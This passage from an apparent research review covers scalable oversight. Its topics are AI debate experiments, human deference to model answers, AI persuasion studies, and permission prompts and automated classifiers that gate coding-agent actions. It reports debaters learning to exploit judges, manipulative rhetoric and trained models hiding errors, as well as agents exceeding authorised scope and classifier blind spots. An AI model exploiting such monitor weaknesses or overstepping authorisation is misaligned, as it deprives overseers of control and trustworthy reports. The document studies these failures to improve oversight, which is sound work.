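Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on many kinds of task, using weak language models as judges. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. The early successes therefore show that debate can bring out facts the judge has not seen, but they are much weaker evidence that it helps when the judge can read an argument and cannot follow it.

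### The comparison with deference

In most of these experiments, researchers had the consultant argue for the right answer half the time. A judge who always agreed with it would score 50%, which is easy to beat. Real systems are usually right, and evaluators know this. Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that an oversight method should have to beat *simple deference*, which means accepting whatever the model under evaluation says.

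Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers and is right 90% of the time. Three invented evaluators judge all of them.

| Evaluator | Accepts, out of 900 right answers | Rejects, out of 100 wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Sceptical | 810 | 60 | 87% |
| Discerning | 870 | 60 | 93% |

If a model is right 90% of the time, an evaluator who always agrees with it is also right 90% of the time, but she catches none of the errors that oversight is meant to catch. Her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, because she is as likely to approve a wrong answer as a right one. To score higher than she does, an evaluator must reject more wrong answers than right ones. This gets harder as models improve. If the model were right 99% of the time, 1,000 answers would contain only ten errors, and an evaluator who found them all would score no higher than the one who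 always agrees if she also rejected ten right answers.

Judging oversight by accuracy alone can also make it look worse than it is. The sceptical evaluator scores below simple deference, yet her approval has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. She rejects 90 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if missing an error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection. For a command that might delete a database, missing an error does far more harm than that. Recchia and colleagues' test is therefore a good one when the two mistakes are about equally harmful. Otherwise, a developer needs to know how many errors the evaluator catches and how many right answers she rejects.

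### Two tests with human evaluators

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person estimated the probability that each answer was right, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, then gave a new estimate. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question. When the researchers had asked the model directly beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was usually right. Half of them also saw model-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

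Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. Those who saw both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, and the improvement did not differ significantly between the groups. But on the questions the model got wrong, where oversight matters most, people who saw both arguments were more accurate than the others. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

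Participants answered 768 questions, including 192 that the model had got wrong. They got 72 of those 192 right. Since they scored 71% overall, they must have gone wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly. They often overruled the model, but they lost more right answers than they gained. They were only about 1.3 times as likely to agree with the model when it was right as when it was wrong.

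Even the 72 successes were partly luck. In 20 of them, the model switched during the conversation to supporting the right answer. In 40, participants either noticed a contradiction in the model's responses or worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that catching contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

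The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on similar subjects. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers saw its answer with an explanation, then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, so neither group did better than if they had always accepted GPT-4's answer.

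After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant might check three claims in an explanation, find that two are true and trust the conclusion more, even though the third is wrong. But misleading web pages can also make people more confident in a wrong answer, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations. A group of ten who never saw GPT-4's answers also scored 73%. Two of them, with 90% and 88%, did better than all 106 freelancers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may therefore have moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers towards the model's own, but this is weak evidence because the group was small and not part of the randomised comparison.

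The research questions may have failed because they were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. *RubricBench* (2026) reports a similar problem with checklists. Two experienced annotators each compared outputs on 100 items, and they were right 92% of the time with checklists written by people but only 61% with checklists written by a model. Help from an AI system can take up attention that the evaluator would have used better on her own.

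Financial incentives did not solve the problem either. The first wave of freelancers did slightly worse with the research questions than without them. In the second wave, freelancers earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer and this gap disappeared, but accuracy stayed at about 75%. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who checked an AI system's suggestions showed a weak tendency to under-report errors, which saved them work, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

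#### Why the earlier result looked better

Recchia and colleagues then reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people working with a model had done better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached the wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If participants had succeeded by cross-examining the model, one might expect longer conversations to go better.

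Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A participant might know 30% of the answers for certain and use a model that is right on 70% of the other questions. Together they would score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%, although she never judged whether any of the model's answers were correct. She adds less to the score as models correctly answer more of the questions she knows, and nothing once they correctly answer all of them.

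The data fit this explanation but do not establish it, because a hard question can cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. On questions about a long text, the number of messages made no difference. Still, the result from 2022 is no longer clear evidence that ordinary people can find a model's errors by talking to it.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

The division of labour has passed the deference test. Jain and colleagues built an AI rater that searches the web and judges whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini is accurate. It produces 50 verdicts on each sentence, takes the most common one and uses the share that agree as its confidence. The rater was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. People working without it were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when several of them voted.

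On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the people's votes were right 71.3% of the time. Using their votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, adding about 30 correct verdicts. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the measured accuracy, but the method also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

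They then tried ten forms of assistance for the people rating the doubtful sentences. Showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made people rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and the relevant quotations helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This fits Recchia and colleagues' results, in which people used evidence well when nobody had told them what to conclude from it. As the raters became more practised, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that showed the AI's opinion made their ratings worse.

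The method also leaves the AI rater's confident errors unchecked. From Jain and colleagues' figures, the rater made about 236 errors, and roughly 125 of them were on sentences where it was confident, so people never saw them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar design, in which an automated judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest. The paper reports confident errors, including on pairs of answers designed so that style would mislead the judge, and concludes that no automated judge should be the only one to decide something consequential. Dividing the work this way improves average accuracy, but how well it protects against serious errors depends on whether the AI is less confident when it makes them.

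### Persuasion without an opponent

An assistant that knows more than the evaluator may also be better at changing her mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who argue professionally or competitively. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text chat with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

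The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Letting the debaters practise against the AI narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to a charity from a £1 bonus.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share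 of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These participants discussed policies that have no agreed right answer, heard one side and had no reason to check anything. They were not acting as evaluators, so the study does not show that an AI assistant would lead a careful judge to the wrong answer. But it gives a reason to distrust an evaluator's feeling that she has learned a lot from an explanation, because false claims produced that feeling as strongly as true ones. It also supports limiting how much an assistant writes, though the shortened messages still moved opinions as much as the best debaters did, and nothing suggests they were more accurate.

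Among the participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about politics but much less so about oversight, because an evaluator gives her verdict soon after encountering the argument.

### Whether truth is easier to defend

A defender of debate can accept all of this and argue that debate still works with judges who are open to persuasion, as long as the true side moves them further when both sides argue as well as they can. If a skilled lie moves a judge 13 points and an equally skilled rebuttal moves her 14 points back, she ends up closer to the truth than she started. Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate supports this view. But if she cannot tell true claims from false ones when she hears a single speaker, the true side's advantage has to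 come from the rebuttal, and she must then be able to tell a sound rebuttal from a bogus one.

Carro and colleagues tested whether reading an AI debate improves human judgement, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate of three short turns per side and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

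The improvement is statistically significant but easy to overrate. People who start below 50% would improve even if they chose at random the second time. The percentages correspond to 92 participants, and if that many people guessed at random, they would score at least 57.6% about one time in eleven. Groups of judges did better. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when they voted after the debate, with confident members' votes counting for more.

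Carro and colleagues gave the same questions to five commercial models that they had chosen as weaker than the debater. Without reading any debate, these models were right 85–93% of the time. None of the judges' scores comes near this, so someone who only wanted the right answer would have done better to ask one of the models and believe it. The experiment is still useful because it suggests that truth has some advantage with human judges even when the debaters have no hidden text to quote.

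That advantage did not carry over reliably to AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. In another test, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to start with either true or false beliefs, then had them discuss the debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their view more often (16.5%) than judges in a wrong minority (8.6%). When the panel mixed models, the pattern reversed, with 11.1% of judges in a correct minority giving up their view and 27.8% in a wrong minority, so the choice of judges may matter as much as whether the claim is true.

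In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how slanted rhetoric affects people judging a debate. They wrote debates about detective stories, with one model accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In some versions one side used a manipulative style, such as padding its case or adding needless jargon, while the facts of the story stayed the same. Among 369 participants, the manipulative style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. An honest debater who would otherwise win 55% of the verdicts would win only about 46% against such an opponent. Only 30% of participants could identify the manipulative side afterwards, and those who did were less likely to vote for it.

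The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge. Only one side used them at a time, whereas an honest debater in an ordinary debate could adopt the same style or point out the manipulation. But training rewards whatever wins, so developers should expect models to find the styles that work. The systems that Wen and colleagues trained on plausible-sounding rewards similarly found ways to hide their errors. A judge's consistent weakness for jargon matters more than random mistakes, which neither side can plan for, because a dishonest debater can learn to exploit it.

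Some direct evidence about training exists, but all of it comes from AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their result as the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit flaws in their reward less than models given standard training on AI feedback. They also cite a mathematics experiment in which debate training improved accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. No comparable result exists yet for human judges, whose verdicts are slower and more expensive to collect.

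The condition may also stop holding as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) that measured how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger system in four games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in skill, but the rate fell in every game as the system became stronger.

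## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

When a programming agent needs permission to run a command, it pauses and shows the command to the user. She can allow it once, refuse it, or, in many tools, tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. Because she decides before the command runs, refusing a harmful one can prevent the harm altogether.

### What the prompt leaves out

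The text of a command often doesn't show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes "make clean && make" in both, so the user sees the same prompt. The command runs whatever instructions the project's files list under "clean". In one project, those instructions delete only build files that the computer can regenerate, but in the other they delete the source code and its whole history.

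Users can see the proposed change when an agent asks to edit a file, but they may see only the program's name when it asks to run one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on how agents handle files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, though approving it authorises anything the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of trouble and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. Of those 105, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking and 31 involved an uninformative prompt, with some involving both.

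The user has to work out what the command will do in this project, whether that falls within what she asked for, and whether she could undo it. Earlier steps can change the answer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine. The request breaks her instruction only because of where the file's contents came from, which the prompt doesn't show.

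Once an evaluator approves a command, it runs with whatever access the agent has. It may delete data or expose a password without changing the finished code, so a later code review won't reveal it. If she has clicked "don't ask again", her approval covers commands she has never seen.

### What approval rates show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people scrutinize permission requests less as they answer many similar ones.

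The rate alone can't establish that, since most of the commands may be harmless. OpenAI says that Auto-review, an automated reviewer that doesn't get tired, approves around 99% of the requests it handles for the programming agent Codex. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful, but agents may also have proposed fewer bad commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as evidence that users look at plans more closely than at prompts for single actions, but the rate could also be high because a plan combines many decisions. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, she will object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.386), even if she reads each step no more carefully than a prompt. Users may also reject a plan to refine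 it before work begins.

The ways users avoid the prompts are more informative. Anthropic found that 62% of users had ever switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run automatically. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice is almost the same as allowing everything.

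Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. A developer who carefully reviews an agent's code may therefore still approve the commands that produced it without close review. However, the developers were reporting their own habits, and skipping review of a routine action can be a sensible use of time.

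### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous.

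The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). *Auto mode*, in which a language model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what approval fatigue would produce. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said that it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the start. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Other causes may include habits from earlier work or prompts that are hard to understand.

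Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. Some may reasonably have assumed that commands in a test environment could do no real damage. The study therefore probably understates how well developers protect their own databases, although Grigorev's accident shows that having something to lose is not always enough. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that constant prompts do not make people act safely, but noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

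Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had real projects at stake, but they chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

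### How much one approval tells us

The likelihood ratio of an approval puts a number on these results. Suppose that users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. The ratio is 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a million commands would produce these results:

| | Safe commands | Dangerous commands | Dangerous per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
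| Approved | 969,030 | 864 | 0.89 |
| Refused | 29,970 | 136 | 4.5 |

An approval thus lowers the probability that a command is dangerous only from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.89 in 1,000. A refusal is more informative because it raises the probability to about 4.5 in 1,000, but more than 99% of the refused commands would still be safe.

This calculation is illustrative because it combines figures from two populations, ordinary users at work (97%) and paid testers (86.4%). The 97% also covers all prompts, though it should be close to the rate for safe prompts if dangerous commands are rare.

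*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports both rates for one group. The study's 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the excessive ones, so their approvals have a likelihood ratio of 2.3, about twice the value in the calculation above.

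The participants had an easier job than Claude Code users. They saw only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language, including the recipient or amount. Excessive actions were also common enough to keep them alert. "Excessive" means only that the task did not call for the action. Participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight 88% of the time, and some would presumably have welcomed it.

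### When asking more often makes things worse

A cautious developer might respond to missed dangers by requiring approval for more actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this could backfire. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and asks a human reviewer about those above a threshold. The reviewer catches a dangerous action with a probability, r, that depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

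r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through because the guard doesn't ask about them or because the reviewer is too tired to catch them. Lowering the guard's threshold for asking reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. Suppose the reviewer still has 20 dangerous actions to review, and one more question about a harmless action lowers the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points. That question adds 0.4 missed dangerous actions on average.

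Turan ran the simulation on 125 hand-labelled actions and compared asking about all of them with the best threshold for each capacity:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

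The study had no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says that the result follows from that assumption and needs to be tested in a human study. The effect sizes mean little for ordinary use, because Turan chose hard cases and labelled two thirds of the 125 actions as dangerous.

The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If real reviewers resemble the testers, saving their attention won't help much unless the prompts also become easier to judge. Still, the model includes a drawback of prompting that a developer can easily overlook, which is that asking about a harmless action uses attention the reviewer may need for a later prompt.

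### Asking less often

One way to reduce permission prompts is to run the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps most mistakes from doing damage outside it. The agent then needs permission only to access anything outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, sandboxes are safe but take work to maintain, because each new capability must be configured separately and tasks that need network access break the isolation.

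Users can also set rules in advance. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. It didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules, and it blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than asking about every action.

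Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the difficult decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. This is partly because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts. But even counting their automatic refusals, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead.

It isn't clear why participants approved so much. Yan's study cannot separate the effect of writing rules from other differences between the designs, and a session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter. But the result shows that reducing the number of prompts doesn't always improve decisions. Participants felt equally in control under both designs, so they would not have noticed the problem from their own impressions.

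### Approving a whole plan

A developer can also have people approve a plan once instead of approving each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this option and gives Devin as an example, a programming agent that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code.

People may be better at judging an agent's plan than its individual commands. In the survey of developers, 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user can tell from a plan that the agent has misunderstood her without knowing what any command does.

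However, approving a plan doesn't settle which commands the agent will use to carry it out. Grigorev wanted the duplicate resources gone and would presumably have approved a plan to delete them. The danger came from a state file that the agent replaced along the way. Plan approval therefore needs a further check whenever the agent departs from the plan or reaches a step that it can't undo. Developers seem to want such checks, as 65% of those surveyed would like an agent to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

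### Showing the consequences

Prompts could also include more of what the reviewer would otherwise have to work out herself. Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the *Cumulative Consent Ledger*, that quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action and states what that action would accomplish given the steps so far. In the invoice example, the screen shows that the attachment contains material from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, but not whether this breaks her rule. She can open the recorded events behind each statement and check them.

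They tested the ledger against three other screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer decided whether to approve each of 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The likelihood ratios in the table follow from the approval rates.

| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
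| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.6 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The ledger contains the same facts as the full log, so comparing the two isolates the effect of organising those facts. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. A benefit from the ledger's arrangement is plausible but unproven. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with both the ledger and the full log.

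The volunteers also didn't face the same fatigue or routine as Claude Code users, since they each made only 12 decisions and half the requests were bad. At the median times in the study, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes with the ledger and 27 minutes with short descriptions. Few developers would keep that up, so the ledger makes most sense for a small number of important actions.

The ledger also depends on software to work out the consequences correctly. In a separate test, this software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who trusts the summary may be less likely to notice the violations it misses than one who knows she must check for herself. Hossain and colleagues propose testing this by showing people deliberately wrong summaries.

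Wu, Chen and colleagues take a more direct approach with Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox before approval. Caper records what the command did, such as which files it deleted, and a language model compares this with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. In tests where an ordinary-looking command concealed a destructive tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems tested. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

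A person could use the same record of effects instead of guessing what "make clean" does. But Caper can undo only changes inside the sandbox, so it blocks outside connections. Sending an email or changing a live database therefore still requires a decision in advance.

### Automated review with human appeal

Claude Code's auto mode moves approval decisions from the user to a model. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a *classifier*, a language model that decides whether to allow them. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that later versions start in it on every plan.

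The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders the blocked actions. In Anthropic's tests, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%.

When the classifier refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system from OpenAI, called Auto-review, in which the reviewer is a separate agent. If the reviewer denies a request, the main agent must find a safer path or stop and ask the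 user. Auto-review reduces stops for human approval by a factor of about 200.

These reviewers also make mistakes. In March, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the request doesn't mention.

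Independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) also looked for such mistakes in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, giving auto mode 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. According to Yan, auto mode missed some of the actions that went too far. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and systems, reports that enforcement by language models offers little transparency or accountability, and that users can't always control it.

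### What the person still contributes

The people in Anthropic's study would have added almost nothing as a second check on individual commands. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, they blocked six (5%), compared with 15% of those it caught. Letting either a person or auto mode block a command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People can help more with judging what the user has authorised, which is the question the classifier gets wrong most often. If an agent takes "clean up old branches" to include branches that colleagues use, the user knows whether she meant that. She can answer without understanding the command if the agent asks about the branches instead of just displaying the code. Her answer also gives permission, which a classifier can only infer from what she said before.

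Appeals could direct her attention to the actions most likely to be dangerous. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the classifier blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's March tests. About one in six of the blocked actions would then be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if she reviewed every action. Reviewing only blocked actions would use her limited capacity much better, and it is closer to the conditions in which Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did well. Whether people decide appeals carefully is still an open question, and someone who has just watched her agent get stuck three times has an obvious reason to let it through.

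Appeals can't help with dangerous actions that the classifier allows, because nobody sees them in time. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. That advice is sound only if users review actions much better than the testers did. Otherwise it could produce what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

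#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output.

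The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary programming agent would usually be in neither group.

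Awareness may also be a weak remedy. In the survey of developers, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how freely they approve. This doesn't show that Article 14 will fail, because knowing about such problems isn't the same as knowing about one's own automation bias. Gaube and colleagues propose the more demanding standard of judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could apply this to permission prompts by occasionally inserting harmless imitations of dangerous commands and counting how many its reviewers stop.

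## Consent to the risks of AI systems

Unlike a thumbs-up, which expresses an opinion about an answer, consent can make it permissible to do something to a person that would otherwise wrong her. It turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift. Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) calls this power "moral magic", a term borrowed from the philosopher Heidi Hurd.

Medical ethics has the most developed account of how consent works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to a particular party doing a particular thing to her, under a certain description. A patient who agrees to let a surgeon examine her knee has not agreed to an operation. A patient can also consent without speaking, as when she sees a nurse approaching with a syringe and doesn't object, but silence counts as consent only where there is a convention that it does.

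A consent requirement lets one patient stop a treatment that every doctor recommends. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, give two general reasons for relying on consent: people tend to know their own interests best, and being able to decide for oneself is valuable in itself. Only the first reason weakens if AI systems become good at predicting which choices people will later be glad they made.

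A valid refusal requires less understanding than valid consent does. If a patient refuses safe surgery because she has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to correct her, doctors still may not force her to have it. Likewise, mistaken fear does not invalidate a person's refusal of an AI system, though mistaken confidence may invalidate their consent to one.

### Capacity, information and voluntariness

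Consent is valid only if the person is able to make the decision (*capacity*), knows enough about it (*information*) and makes it freely (*voluntariness*).

#### Capacity

The law mostly treats capacity as a status that adults have and young children lack. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran et al., 2025) draws on work that instead describes vulnerability as something that changes with circumstances and that a designer can increase. The paper is about social robots, which smile, hesitate or follow a person's gaze to get a social response. In one experiment it describes, people doing a dull task knew they could stop whenever they liked, but when they tried to, a robot urged them to go on, and almost half obeyed. In another, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it adapted its script to their cultural background.

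Berzuk and colleagues conclude that information alone may not protect people's choices, since someone can know that a robot is a machine and still respond to it as a companion. They cite evidence that people react more strongly to physical robots than to characters on a screen, so these results may overstate the problem for chatbots. But chatbot users can become attached too. In 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed the chatbot's erotic conversations, and users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention. A user this attached may understand a product's risks and still struggle to weigh them against losing it.

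Lack of time can undermine consent, much as incapacity can. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes criteria for valid consent that include paying adequate attention. By that standard, a competent adult who clicks "accept" just to close a window has not validly consented.

#### Information

Most measurements of what people read and understand come from research on privacy notices, and Solove collects much of it. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor found that the average notice was 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes ten minutes, so someone who used 100 services would need about 17 hours to read each notice once. Marotta-Wurgler found that people almost always ignore software licence agreements, however prominently a company displays them.

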